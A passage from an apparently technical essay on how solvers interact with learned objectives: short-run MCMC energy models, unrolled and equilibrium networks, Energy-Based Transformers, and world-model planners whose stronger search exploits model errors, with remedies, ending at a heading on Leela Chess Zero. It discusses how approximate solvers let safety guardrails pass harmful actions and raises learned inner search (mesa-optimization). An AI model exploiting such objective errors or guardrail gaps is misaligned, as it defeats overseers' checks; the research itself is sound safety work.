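The output is now exactly right, but the energy has its minimum at the wrong answer, 4/3 (about 1.33). The energy is 0 there and 1/9 at the right answer. If the solver keeps running, it moves away from the right answer to 1.17, then 1.25, and converges to 1.33. Upgrading the solver therefore makes the system worse, and an auditor who reads the energy will expect the answer 4/3, which the system doesn't output.

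If the designers write the energy by hand and fix m at 1, the same two steps give 0.75. That answer is wrong, but the energy's slope there is not zero, so anyone who checks it can see that the solver hasn't finished. Training through the solver moves the error from the output into the objective, where tests of the output won't find it.

If the steepness of the energy is fixed, training with more steps brings its minimum m closer to the right output, 1. For a solver that takes K steps, training sets m to 1/(1 − 2⁻ᴷ), which is 2 for one step, 1.03 for five and 1.001 for ten. But if the energy is a(θ − m)² and training can also adjust a, each step covers a fraction a/2 of the remaining distance to m. Ten steps with a = 0.26 then cover about three quarters of the way to m, just as two steps did with a = 1, so m = 4/3 again gives the right output. Different energies can also give the right output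 for the same number of steps. For the two-step solver, a = 2 and m = 1 work too, and the guess then stays at 1 however long the solver runs. A loss that depends only on the final guess cannot distinguish this energy from the faulty one with a = 1 and m = 4/3.

### Short-run MCMC

Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained image generators in almost exactly this way in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*. They used a convolutional network that assigns an energy to every possible image. To generate an image, they started from random noise and took a fixed number of Langevin steps, usually 100. In training, they lowered the energy of real images and raised the energy of generated ones. This is the standard rule for fitting such a model, but it requires fair samples from the distribution the energy defines, and 100 steps from noise don't produce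 them.

The images still looked realistic. Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On photographs of celebrities, the method scored 23.0, compared with 32.7 for a well-known adversarial generator and 79.1 for a variational autoencoder.

The images look right because the training rule stops changing the network only when generated and real images agree, on average, in the features that the network's parameters control. This condition applies to the images that the short run produces, whatever distribution the energy defines. On the energy (θ − m)², the rule moves m in proportion to the difference between the average right answer and the average generated one. It stops at m = 4/3, where the two-step solver's average output equals the average right answer, 1.

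Nijkamp and colleagues call the result "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" but argue that it is a valid generator. They keep the short-run sampler and discard the energy. Their tests with a smaller network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, show how the energy adapted to the number of steps.

| Langevin steps | Average gradient | Steps × gradient | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
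| 5 | 7.78 | 38.9 | 213.1 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 38.5 | 182.5 |
| 25 | 1.76 | 44.0 | 92.1 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 48.5 | 68.3 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 49.0 | 63.8 |

The number of steps rose twentyfold, but the product of steps and gradient rose by only about a quarter. With fewer steps, training produced a steeper energy, so each run still moved far enough.

A companion paper, *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2019), examined what happens when the sampler runs longer. The images became oversaturated and unrealistic, while their energy fell far below that of real photographs. The paper reports the same defect in every earlier model of this kind that it examined, and concludes that such an energy function does not define even an approximate density for the training images. When the sampler adds little noise, training adjusts the network's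 gradient so that the distance moved per step, times the number of steps, roughly equals the average distance from a noise image to a real one. The sampler then moves in a nearly straight line and stops when its steps run out.

The first paper recommends using as many steps as the compute budget allows, because for a fixed energy each extra step brings the samples closer to the energy's distribution. The second found that with little noise, training with more steps didn't improve the sampling, because the network shrank the steps in proportion. Both findings can be right, since retraining changes the energy, as it did when a fell to 0.26.

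Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues also trained energies whose long-run samples looked realistic. They had to match the noise to the scale of the data and run the sampler for about 20,000 steps from noise, or for 500 steps if each run continued from an earlier one. A meaningful energy therefore takes more computation to train. A designer who wants only good images can skip the extra computation, but then has a learned generator and no stated objective that describes its output.

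### Unrolled networks

In the energy models, the solver was standard and training changed the objective. An unrolled network reverses this. Its designers take a known algorithm for a written objective, turn a fixed number of its iterations into the layers of a network, and let training adjust the numbers inside each layer. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced the method for sparse coding, the task of describing a signal as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary. For a signal x and a dictionary D, the aim is to find the code y that minimizes

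½‖x − Dy‖² + α‖y‖₁.

The first term measures how badly the code reproduces the signal. The second sums the absolute values of the code's entries, which favours codes with many zeros. The classic algorithm, ISTA, alternates between a gradient step on the first term and shrinking every entry towards zero. The unrolled version, LISTA, keeps this pattern but learns the matrices and the amount of shrinking for each layer.

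Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023), in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, trained a ten-layer LISTA on 32,000 grey-scale images. They ran ISTA for 10,000 iterations on each image to get the correct codes, and trained the network to match them at its last layer. On new images, the last layer's code was almost exactly right, but the network did not reach it by steadily reducing the objective from layer to layer. The objective hardly changed across the middle layers, and the total size of the code's entries was about the same after the ninth layer as after the first.

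Training did not require each layer to lower the energy. A two-layer network for the thermometer could move the guess from 0 to 5 and then to 1. The energy would rise from 2 to 17 before falling to 1, but the training loss would be the same as if the guess had moved from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1. When Hadou and colleagues required progress from every layer except the first, the first layer raised the objective. They took this as a sign that the direction of an unconstrained layer is largely arbitrary.

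The route a network takes to its answer affects how it copes with disturbances. In a small least-squares problem, Hadou and colleagues added noise at the third step. Gradient descent recovered because each later step still moved downhill from the current guess. The unrolled network ended further from the optimum than it had started. They acknowledge that such noise is artificial, but LISTA also did worse than a version whose layers were required to descend when they changed the input images. Intermediate layers aren't always so erratic. In a five-layer network that filled in the missing centre of a face, the image improved steadily from layer to layer without that requirement, although the part of the objective that measured the image's plausibility rose and fell.

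*Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) extended the work to problems with hard constraints, which are more directly relevant to guardrails. The test problems were to minimize a quadratic function of 1,000 variables subject to 812 linear constraints. One network proposed values for the variables, and another adjusted the penalties for violating each constraint. Hadou and Ribeiro trained these networks with and without a requirement that the layers make progress on average.

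| | Gap to the optimal cost | Average violation | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the requirement | 3.30% | 0.553% | 11.97% |
| With the requirement | 4.28% | 0.024% | 1.40% |
| Conventional solver, same time limit | 0.39% | 0.059% | 2.49% |

The networks without the requirement achieved a slightly better cost but broke the constraints over 20 times as much on average, so a comparison of cost alone would have favored them. The conventional solver also left some violations because it had to stop at the time limit, so learning isn't the only cause. All these violations are small relative to the constraint limits, but even a small violation may be unacceptable when the constraint is about keeping away from people. A hard constraint rules out trading safety for task performance only if the problem is solved exactly, and an approximate solver can return a plan that breaks it. Hadou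 and Ribeiro prove bounds on the violations of their trained networks, but the bounds hold on average over many problems, not for each problem.

### Deep equilibrium models

Some networks run a solver without any objective in the ordinary sense. A deep equilibrium model, as *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) describes it, replaces a stack of layers with one learned map f that the network applies to its own output. For an input x, it looks for a state z* with

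z* = f(z*, x),

and a further component, often a simple linear classifier, reads the answer from z*. People choose the solver and the condition it has to meet, but the condition requires only that another application of f leave the state unchanged. One can call the squared gap between f(z, x) and z an objective, but the maps 0.5z + 0.5 and 0.5z + 50 both bring this gap to zero, one at 1 and the other at 100. Whether the fixed point is a good answer depends entirely on what training put into f.

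The map also needn't be a contraction. *Subhomogeneous Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024) notes that a fixed point may not exist, and that if there are several, the same input and weights can produce different results. For example, the map tanh(2z) has stable fixed points near 0.96 and −0.96, and the starting state determines which one iteration reaches. Starting from 0.1 leads to the positive one, and starting from −0.1 leads to the negative one.

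Sato and Iiduka measured how far such a model was from the theory's conditions. They tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and stopped the solver when the relative gap fell below 0.001 or after 18 rounds. The standard model used all 18 rounds on average, so it typically reached the limit before coming within this tolerance of its fixed point. It still classified 93.23% of the images correctly. They then redesigned the map so they could set an upper bound on r.

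| Model | Upper bound on r | Average rounds at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None set | 18.0 | 93.23% |
| Redesigned, loose bound | 14.43 | 15.5 | 93.73% |
| Redesigned, middle bound | 1.0 | 4.8 | 91.44% |
| Redesigned, tight bound | 0.03 | 2.0 | 90.47% |

Only the tight bound guarantees convergence, and the version with that bound was the least accurate. It needs two rounds because 0.03 × 0.03 is below 0.001. The iteration can still converge when the bound is above 1, since the bound covers the worst case, and the version with the loose bound often stopped early. But these results give a designer who cares about accuracy a reason to prefer a model without the guarantee. They also suggest that the classifier had learned to read the state where the solver usually stops, whether or not that state was a fixed point.

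### Running longer than in training

Giving a model's solver more time directly tests whether the model has adapted to the solver's budget. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) trained models on 9-by-9 mazes and on 32-bit strings, then tested them on larger mazes and strings of other lengths with many more iterations.

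The outcome depended on what they call path independence, meaning that a model ends up in the same place whatever state it starts from. Their example of a path-independent rule is (x + 1)/2, the rule behind the thermometer update, which leads to 1 from any starting value. The rule x + 1 is path-dependent because its result depends on the starting value and the number of rounds. To measure path independence in a trained network, they started the solver on one input from the final state it had reached on another, then compared the result with the one from the usual starting state. In general, path-independent models kept improving with more iterations, while path-dependent ones got worse beyond the number used in training. Training with random starting states or varying numbers of iterations made models more path-independent and better at harder puzzles. Penalizing path independence had the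 opposite effect.

In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) use a transformer to assign an energy to each possible prediction and gradient descent to search for a prediction with low energy. They train the network through the solver by starting from a random prediction, taking N gradient steps, comparing the result with the correct next word, and propagating the error back through all N steps. The two-step example uses the same procedure on a much smaller scale, so the same mismatch could arise here. To prevent it, they vary the number and size of the steps, add noise to them, and continue some runs from stored earlier ones.

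They then measured how much extra steps improved predictions on a bracket-matching task unlike the training text. With the full training recipe, the gain was 7.19%. Training without a random number of steps eliminated the gain, and training without random step sizes made predictions 1.47% worse with extra steps. But training without noise raised the gain to 17.2%, and training without stored runs raised it to 14.8%. The full recipe was best only when the system also generated several predictions and chose the one with the lowest energy. So extra solver time can help, but the benefit depends on training details that don't appear in the objective. These results come from one task and fairly small models, so the exact percentages may not carry over to others.

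The two-step example suggests why varying the number of steps helps. If training requires the right answer after both two and three steps, the energy a(θ − m)² must have a = 2 and m = 1, so its minimum is at the right answer. Real networks are far more flexible, so training with a few step counts won't necessarily determine the whole energy.

Other systems stop early by design. Dehmamy and colleagues explain that they don't need NRGPT's steps to reach a minimum because they want varied samples. Full convergence would be a different task from the one the model learned. By contrast, stopping MesaNet's layers early didn't hurt predictions because by then they had almost reached the exact solution.

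### The amortization gap

In variational inference, one can calculate exactly how much an imperfect solver loses, because log p(x) − ELBO(q) equals the KL divergence from q to the posterior. To see why, write the joint probability p(θ, x) in the ELBO as p(θ | x) times p(x). Since log p(x) doesn't depend on θ, it comes out of the average over q, and the remaining terms equal minus the KL divergence.

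Now let q* be the best distribution in the chosen family for this x, and let q_net be the one that an amortized network outputs. Adding and subtracting ELBO(q*) splits the total loss in two:

log p(x) − ELBO(q_net) = [log p(x) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q_net)].

The first bracket is the approximation gap and the second is the amortization gap. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud used this split in 2018 to study variational autoencoders, which train a generative model and an amortized network together.

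In the thermometer problem, allowing only distributions with variance 1 gave an approximation gap of 0.15 for every reading. Suppose the network has learned to multiply the reading x by 0.4 when it should multiply by 0.5. Its mean is then off by 0.1x, and the amortization gap is the square of that error, or 0.04 for a reading of 2. Over typical readings, which have a variance of 2, the gap averages 0.02, so the network looks nearly perfect in training. For a reading of 10, the amortization gap is 1, which is most of the total gap. Taking some gradient steps on the ELBO for that reading would reduce the amortization gap, but not the approximation gap.

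When developers train the model and the network together, the model can also adapt to the network. The ELBO equals log p(x) minus the divergence, so a change to the model that lowers log p(x) by 0.05 and the divergence by 0.10 raises the ELBO by 0.05. The new model assigns the data lower probability, but the network matches its posterior more closely. This is the two-step problem with a probabilistic model instead of an energy.

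### The room left to a learned component

Many systems combine a written objective with a network that suggests a starting point for the solver. The network's influence on the answer depends on how close the solver comes to converging. On the thermometer energy, two gradient steps leave a quarter of the initial error, so starting at 5 gives 2 and starting at −3 gives 0. After ten steps, the two answers differ by less than 0.01.

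In short-run MCMC, the starting noise largely determines the finished image. Nijkamp and colleagues found the dependence so strong that they could search for starting noise from which the sampler would closely reproduce a given photograph. This dependence shows that the sampler had not converged, because a converged sampler's output would not depend on its starting point.

More time doesn't help much when many answers score nearly alike. With the energy (θ₁ − 1)² + 0.001θ₂² and a step size of 0.25, θ₁ is almost exactly right after ten steps. After a hundred, the energy is very close to its minimum, but θ₂ still has 95% of the value the network gave it. Similarly, the warehouse cart might have 1,000 routes around the shelves with costs between 2.00 and 2.01. If its planner accepts any route within 0.01 of the best, a network that proposes routes can select any of them, which gives it about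 ten bits of choice per decision. The routes may differ in ways the cost doesn't include, such as which doors they block.

None of these experiments found a network that used this freedom to pursue a target of its own. In LISTA the intermediate steps looked arbitrary, and in the energy models training had fitted the energy to the number of steps. But even a little freedom can matter. Suppose Scientist AI's guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm. If the true chance is 1.5% but the network estimates 0.9%, the guardrail lets the action through.

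## What happens when the stated objective contains a learned part

A better solver can narrow all of these gaps, but if part of the objective is learned, it can also make the answers worse. The learned part contains errors, and the solver searches for the highest-scoring answer, even if an error inflates its score.

### A false dip

Suppose an action a has a true cost of (a − 1)², so the best action is 1. A network trained on examples matches this cost exactly except for a narrow dip at a = 4, where it outputs −1 instead of 9. Gradient descent from 0 stops at 1, where the true cost is 0. A stronger search that compares all the actions finds a learned cost of 0 at a = 1 and −1 at a = 4, so it returns 4, where the true cost is 9. Both solvers worked as intended, but the stronger one gave the worse answer. This is a simple example of over-optimization, because the stronger search improved the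 learned cost by 1 and worsened the true cost by 9.

An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the dip. Suppose actions range from −5 to 5 and the learned cost is below zero only over a stretch 0.1 wide. The network is right on about 99% of random actions, and on all test actions if the test data, like the training data, lie between 0 and 2. But a search that tries N random actions returns a bad one if any of them lands in the dip, because only actions there have a learned cost below zero. The probability is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is about 10% for 10 tries, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500.

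Selection also amplifies smaller errors. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses scores whose errors vary randomly around zero with a typical size of σ. If N candidates are about equally good, the one with the lowest score looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N), an effect called the optimizer's curse. The formula gives 3σ for 100 candidates and 4.3σ for 9,000, so with bell-shaped errors the overestimate grows slowly as the search gets larger. A rare large error has no effect until the search finds it, but then it determines the answer.

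### Energy-Based Transformers

In the Energy-Based Transformers that Gladstone and colleagues built, training produces nearly the whole objective. The network assigns an energy E(x, y) to a context x, such as the beginning of a sentence, and a candidate answer y, such as a probability for each possible next token. The system then refines a random y by repeating

y ← y − α∇E(x, y),

where α is the step size and ∇E is the slope of the energy with respect to the answer. The system can use extra computation to take more steps, or to start from several random answers and return the one that ends with the lowest energy.

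The energies have no target values in training, since the loss depends only on the answer after the last step. Because each step already uses a gradient of the network, training needs gradients of gradients. A standard shortcut calculates these with compute proportional to the size of the network. Gladstone and colleagues mostly trained with two or three steps because longer runs were unstable. Runs that short can distort an energy, as the earlier two-step example showed.

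The Energy-Based Transformer had a scaling rate up to 35% higher than that of Transformer++, a strong standard recipe, when both were trained from scratch on web text. The scaling rate is how quickly the loss falls as a resource grows. For example, if ten times as much data reduced the standard model's loss by 10%, a rate 35% higher would reduce the Energy-Based Transformer's loss by about 13%. The advantage was large for data and batch size but slight for parameters and total computation.

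A higher rate doesn't mean a lower loss at the sizes tested, up to 800 million parameters. In one comparison with identical training, the Energy-Based Transformer had a worse perplexity than the standard model on text like its training data (33.4 against 31.4), but it did better on three of four other datasets. The forecast that it would outperform the standard model at commercial scale is an extrapolation from these smaller sizes.

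The other main result is that the Energy-Based Transformer improved with extra computation at test time. On four collections of text unlike the training data, including school mathematics and bracket matching, taking more steps and choosing among several answers improved its perplexity by up to 29%, with the largest gains on the least familiar text. The standard model could not improve this way because it makes exactly one pass per token. Both kinds of model were too small to benefit from writing out their reasoning.

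Energy-Based Transformers had trouble with tasks that have many good answers, such as generating a picture of a given class of object. Gladstone and colleagues suspect that their training favours an energy function with a single minimum. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) reports steady improvement with model size on this task, using a different energy model trained with 40 sampling steps. The difficulty seems to come from the training method rather than from learned energies in general.

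People wrote the training loss, the rule for taking steps and the instruction to prefer low energy. Training determined the energy of each answer, and therefore which answers were preferred. Designers can also leave only part of the energy to training. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a chessboard puzzle in which a network learns the energy of a single constraint, such as that a row must hold one queen. The total energy is the sum over all the constraints, so people can still see which constraints are included.

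### Whether joining verifier and generator prevents false answers

In many earlier systems, one network generated answers and another rated them, and a search could find bad answers that the second network rated highly. Gladstone and colleagues claim that their design avoids such adversarial answers because it has only one network and generates answers by following that network's slope. This should help to some extent, because if a training run falls into the false dip and ends at 4, the loss compares 4 with the correct answer, 1, and training changes the energy that led there. Gladstone and colleagues also report that the gain from choosing the best of five answers rose from 4–8% to 10–14% over the course of training.

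However, training corrects only the dips that its own short runs reach. A random start lands in the dip at a = 4 once in 100 tries. If an answer consisted of ten such numbers and the dip were equally narrow in each, a random start would land in it once in 10²⁰ tries. A longer or cleverer search might still reach the dip. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* points out that returning the lowest-energy answer is the same as best-of-N sampling with −E as the reward, so the optimizer's curse applies here too. Five candidates is a small search, and the claim needs to be tested with thousands.

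### Planning through a learned world model

Planners built on learned world models provide a more direct test, because researchers can carry out a plan in a simulator and compare the result with the prediction. A typical planner uses an encoder to turn camera images into lists of numbers, and its stated cost is the squared distance between the predicted final state and the encoded image of the goal. People wrote the distance formula, but training determined what the numbers represent and which final state the model predicts for each plan. A guardrail cost on predicted states would depend on the same learned parts.

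*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent to plan through DINO-WM, a world model with a ready-made image encoder. On 50 unseen routes through a simulated maze, the predicted distance to the goal fell steadily but the true distance did not, because the planner had found action sequences that worked only in the model.

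Agrawal and colleagues also tested the cross-entropy method, which draws random action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, fits a distribution to them, draws new sequences from it, and repeats. This method produced almost no gap between predicted and true distance. They suggest that gradient descent drifts more easily into states absent from the model's training data.

The cross-entropy method isn't always this reliable. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) executed the method's plan after every round of the search, on tasks that included moving through a door in a wall. Each round tried 300 action sequences and kept the best 30. On the wall task with DINO-WM, 56% of the plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after the standard 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. At round 30, the planner failed on 52% of the problems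 that it had solved at some point in the search.

This happened because the planner came to choose plans mostly on the model's errors. After 10 rounds, about 85% of any difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs, but after 20 rounds only 44% did. Tian and colleagues traced these errors to a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed only one. The model learned both rates and had a normal validation loss. Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%.

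These results are more consistent than they first appear. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, including DINO-WM with the cross-entropy method in the same kind of maze that Agrawal and colleagues used. In that combination, the planner lost none of the problems it had solved. In seven of the thirteen, the planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved, and in the other six it lost at most 8%. Over-optimization is therefore common in these systems but not universal, and it depends on the particular model's errors as much as on the solver.

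### Errors in search and errors in scoring

A plan can fail because the search missed a better action sequence or because the objective scored the sequences wrongly. To tell these apart, Jia and colleagues used the planner's own objective to score an action sequence known to work. If that sequence scores better than everything the planner tried, the search caused the failure. Otherwise, the scoring did.

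On PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, the known solution scored better than every recorded candidate in 17 of 20 failures, so the planner had not found it. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates.

The Metaworld result also shows that the objective failed because its learned predictor gave the written distance the wrong states. When Jia and colleagues applied the distance to the images that the simulator actually produced, it ranked a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time, so the distance itself was a good measure of success. When they applied it to the model's predictions of those images, it did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

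Searching four times as hard brought the plans' actual outcomes closer to the goal when the search had caused the failure, but not when the scoring had. The improvement was clear for only one of the models. Even a perfect model doesn't make up for a weak search. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned predictor with the true simulator and found that the planner barely improved, because it still failed to find good plans.

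### Inputs the model has not seen

A learned objective can also go wrong without any increase in search. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., May 2026) changed the appearance of the PushT task but not its physics. The table gives the percentage of successful plans for three world models.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of the robot's pusher | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
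| Colour of the block | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the background | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

The distance formula was the same in every row, but a new background colour changed the numbers that went into it. Average prediction error was of little use for predicting failure, since the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. This makes it harder to certify a planner by measuring how well its world model predicts.

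In the same month, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that the LeJEPA training method recovers the world's true variables, up to a linear transformation, in a broad class of worlds with steady rules and added noise. If the encoded state is Ms + c, where s lists the true variables, the planner's cost is ‖M(s − s_goal)‖². Provided M loses no information, this cost is zero only at the goal, so the written distance would measure how far the true variables are from their goal values, though perhaps with some directions stretched. This would partly answer Byrnes's worry about what a world model's variables represent, but the predictor could still be wrong about where a plan leads.

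### Sampling from a sharpened language model

Learned objectives don't always fail under extra search. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used a language model's own probabilities as the target. They sampled from a distribution proportional to p(x)⁴, where p(x) is the probability the model assigns to a complete answer x. This gives more weight to answers that were already likely. The corresponding energy is −4 log p(x), where people chose the factor of 4 and p came from training.

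Sampling from Karan and Du's target differs from the usual practice of lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose one possible answer starts with A and has a probability of 0.4, while three start with B and have a probability of 0.2 each. Raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 3 × 0.2⁴, so A is chosen 84% of the time. Sharpening the first token alone compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴, so A is chosen only 16% of the time. The target therefore favours a start that leads to one very likely answer over a start that leads to many unlikely ones.

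The sampler builds the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. Ten times per block, it picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything from there, and accepts or rejects the new version with a Metropolis-Hastings test. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, this raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model from 49.6% to 74.8% with no further training. Reinforcement learning on similar problems reached 78.5%. On a set of programming tasks, the sampler scored 57.3% and reinforcement learning scored 53.7%. Lowering the temperature alone reached 69.0% on MATH500, so most of the gain there didn't depend on MCMC. The full method also generated almost nine times as many tokens.

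Here a learned likelihood was a good target because likely answers tended to be correct and the method samples from the target rather than maximizing it. Accuracy was highest at a power of about 4. As the power grows without limit, the sampler accepts only changes that make the answer more likely, which Karan and Du say isn't necessarily best for reasoning.

The approach did less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the same sampler to a smaller model on AIME, a mathematics competition. On the problems from 2022 to 2024, the sampler solved 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling, while always choosing the most likely next token solved 11.1%. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a language model can give it a high probability, which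 may make it this objective's version of the false dip.

Some of the difficulty may come from the solver. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) finds that the sampler approaches its target slowly because it rewrites from random positions, although only a few decisions in an answer matter much. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples the same target 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy. These two solvers work quite differently but reach similar accuracy, which suggests that much of the accuracy comes from the target itself. But the target only measures how likely text is, so if a false belief is common in the training data, sharpening can make the model repeat it more often.

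### Penalties for uncertainty

Since the solver exploits errors, one remedy is to make it avoid answers where the objective is uncertain. A common way to do this is to train several copies of the learned part and penalize answers on which they disagree. In the opening example, suppose five networks learn the cost and only one has the false dip. At a = 4 they give −1, 9, 9, 9 and 9, which average 7, so the search returns to a = 1 even without a penalty. If all five have the dip, they all give −1, so neither averaging nor the penalty helps.

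Copies of a predictor trained on the same faulty data are likely to share its faults. On the wall task, Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five predictors, and success rose from 39% to 61%, well short of the 82% that correcting the data achieved.

Another approach is to look for plans whose predicted outcomes seem unfamiliar. Tian and colleagues found this unreliable because the planner had already selected for outcomes that looked right. In a cube-moving task, 95% of failed plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be. No score they computed from the predictions distinguished failed plans from successful ones much better than chance.

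They had more success with a consistency check. A small network estimates the actions that would connect two successive predicted states, and the planner penalizes a plan if its actions differ from these estimates. Their world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five lead to the same state, so the check compares only the sum of the five. It adds at most about 3% to planning time. The table shows the percentage of plans that succeeded without replanning, for this check and for two simpler remedies.

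| Remedy | Wall | Cube | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 64 | 77 |
| Keep each action within the range of the training data | 52 | 61 | 70 |
| Stop the search early | 56 | 68 | 77 |
| Consistency check | 76 | 79 | 81 |
| None, twice as many rounds | 28 | 64 | 75 |
| Consistency check, twice as many rounds | 65 | 82 | 80 |

The check is another trained network, so it also makes errors. On the wall task, doubling the search reduced success with the check from 76% to 65%, which suggests that the longer search had begun to find plans that satisfied both networks and still failed. The check can also make a working planner worse. In the maze, adding it reduced DINO-WM's success from 100% to 92%. Tian and colleagues recommend the check only for planners that have failed on many problems in a test.

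### Training the objective against the search

Designers can repair the objective where the solver goes wrong instead of restraining the solver. In the simplest version, they run the strong search, measure the true cost of its answer, add the result to the training data and train again. One measurement of 9 at a = 4 may remove the dip, though the next search might find another.

Agrawal and colleagues tried this with gradient-based planning. They ran the planner's action sequences in a simulator and trained the world model on the results. Success in the maze rose from 68% to 88%, but it stayed at 76% on PushT and 80% on the wall task. They concluded that more coverage of the states a planner visits isn't enough. The method also needs a simulator or some other safe way to find out what a plan would actually do, and that may not exist for the plans that matter most.

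Their second method needs no simulator. It slightly changes the states and actions in the training data, in whatever direction most increases the model's error, and trains the model to still predict the original outcome. This smooths the predicted cost and removes many of the local minima where gradient descent can get stuck. The success rate rose by 16 percentage points on both PushT and the wall task, and by 34 points on a task with a jointed arm. Agrawal and colleagues found that the planner then matched or beat the cross-entropy method on most tasks in a tenth of the time.

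The changes have to be small, because the method trains the model to predict the same result for nearby actions. That prediction is wrong where a small difference matters, as when the cart is a centimetre from a ledge. Agrawal and colleagues report that planning gets worse when the changes are too large. Small changes to recorded examples also can't reveal a false dip far from any of them.

Conservative training deals with errors far from the data by raising the learned cost of answers that the data don't support. If all the examples lie between 0 and 2, the network learns to assign a high cost to a = 4, even though no one has measured the true cost there. This training also raises the cost of good answers that are unfamiliar, so it may prevent the discoveries that made a strong search attractive.

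World models can also keep learning during use. *AdaJEPA* (2026) updates the model once each time the planner replans, which nearly doubled success when the robot had to push unfamiliar shapes. These updates have a safety drawback that the success rate doesn't measure. They change the objective, so an examination before deployment doesn't cover the objective the system is using an hour later.

### Staying close to the data

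Another remedy is to restrict the answers. Keeping each action within the range of the training data helped on the wall task but reduced success on the other two. In the cube task, only 3% of the actions had been outside that range before this limit was applied. The failed plans mostly combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicted badly, so limiting individual actions could not exclude them.

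Jia and colleagues retrieved 30 recorded demonstrations whose starting and final robot positions resembled those in the current task, averaged their actions and carried out the average without using the world model. This solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, compared with at most 87 when they used the model to choose among the demonstrations.

The opening example shows why averaging helps. Suppose demonstrated actions have a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.3. A randomly chosen demonstration has an expected true cost of 0.2² + 0.3 = 0.34, while the average of 30 has an expected cost of 0.2² + 0.3/30 = 0.05. Averaging removes most of the scatter but not the shared error of 0.2. It can also fail when demonstrations differ for good reasons. If half of them steer the cart left around a shelf and half steer it right, the average action steers the cart into the shelf. On PushT, where the model's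 scores were more reliable, Jia and colleagues got better results by starting the search from the demonstrations.

A softer version charges the solver for moving away from the data. Let p₀ be the distribution of answers in the data, and choose a new distribution q that minimizes

(average learned cost under q) + β × KL(q ‖ p₀).

The solution is q(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(−cost(a)/β). Suppose the data put a probability of one in a million on actions in the false dip and nearly all the rest on good actions, which are close to 1. The learned cost is lower by 1 in the dip, so the dip's probability relative to the good actions is multiplied by exp(1/β). The dip's probability is about three in a million with β = 1 and about 2% with β = 0.1. With β = 0.05, the dip is almost 500 times as likely as the good actions. As β falls, the penalty works well up to a point and then fails abruptly, and designers can't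 calculate that point without knowing how deep the dip is.

Karan and Du's target has this form. Using −log p as the cost and the language model itself as p₀ gives p⁴ when β is 1/3. The sampler raises the likelihood of an answer while penalizing any departure from what the model would ordinarily write. This tradeoff may partly explain why the method worked and why very high powers are less attractive.

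### Limiting the search

The easiest remedy is to stop the search sooner. In the opening example, gradient descent from 0 gave the right answer because it never got as far as 4. On the wall task, stopping early raised success from 39% to 56%, with no new network and less computation. The published setup for that task already stops each search after ten rounds and then replans, which is one reason over-optimization had not been obvious. With replanning, the planner succeeded 88% of the time.

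Choosing when to stop requires knowing the true outcomes of plans. Tian and colleagues found the best stopping point by carrying out plans on a separate set of problems, and it differed between tasks. Stopping early also gives up whatever a longer search would have achieved with a sound objective. Even when stopped at the best possible round, the planner solved 56% of the wall problems, compared with 76% for a full search with the consistency check.

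A limit on the planner's search needs to be set in candidates or steps, not seconds. Otherwise a faster processor will let the planner try more candidates against the same learned cost, and the tests that justified the limit will no longer apply.

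## Whether networks still learn their own search when search is built in

The remedies above all act on a solver that people wrote, so they would not affect a second search that training had put inside one of the solver's networks. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that hard-coding the search makes such a second search less likely, because it leaves the network less to do. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, is a close test of this suggestion. Its programmers wrote a tree search and trained a neural network to guide it, and several teams have since checked for signs that the network also looks ahead by itself.

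### Look-ahead in Leela's network

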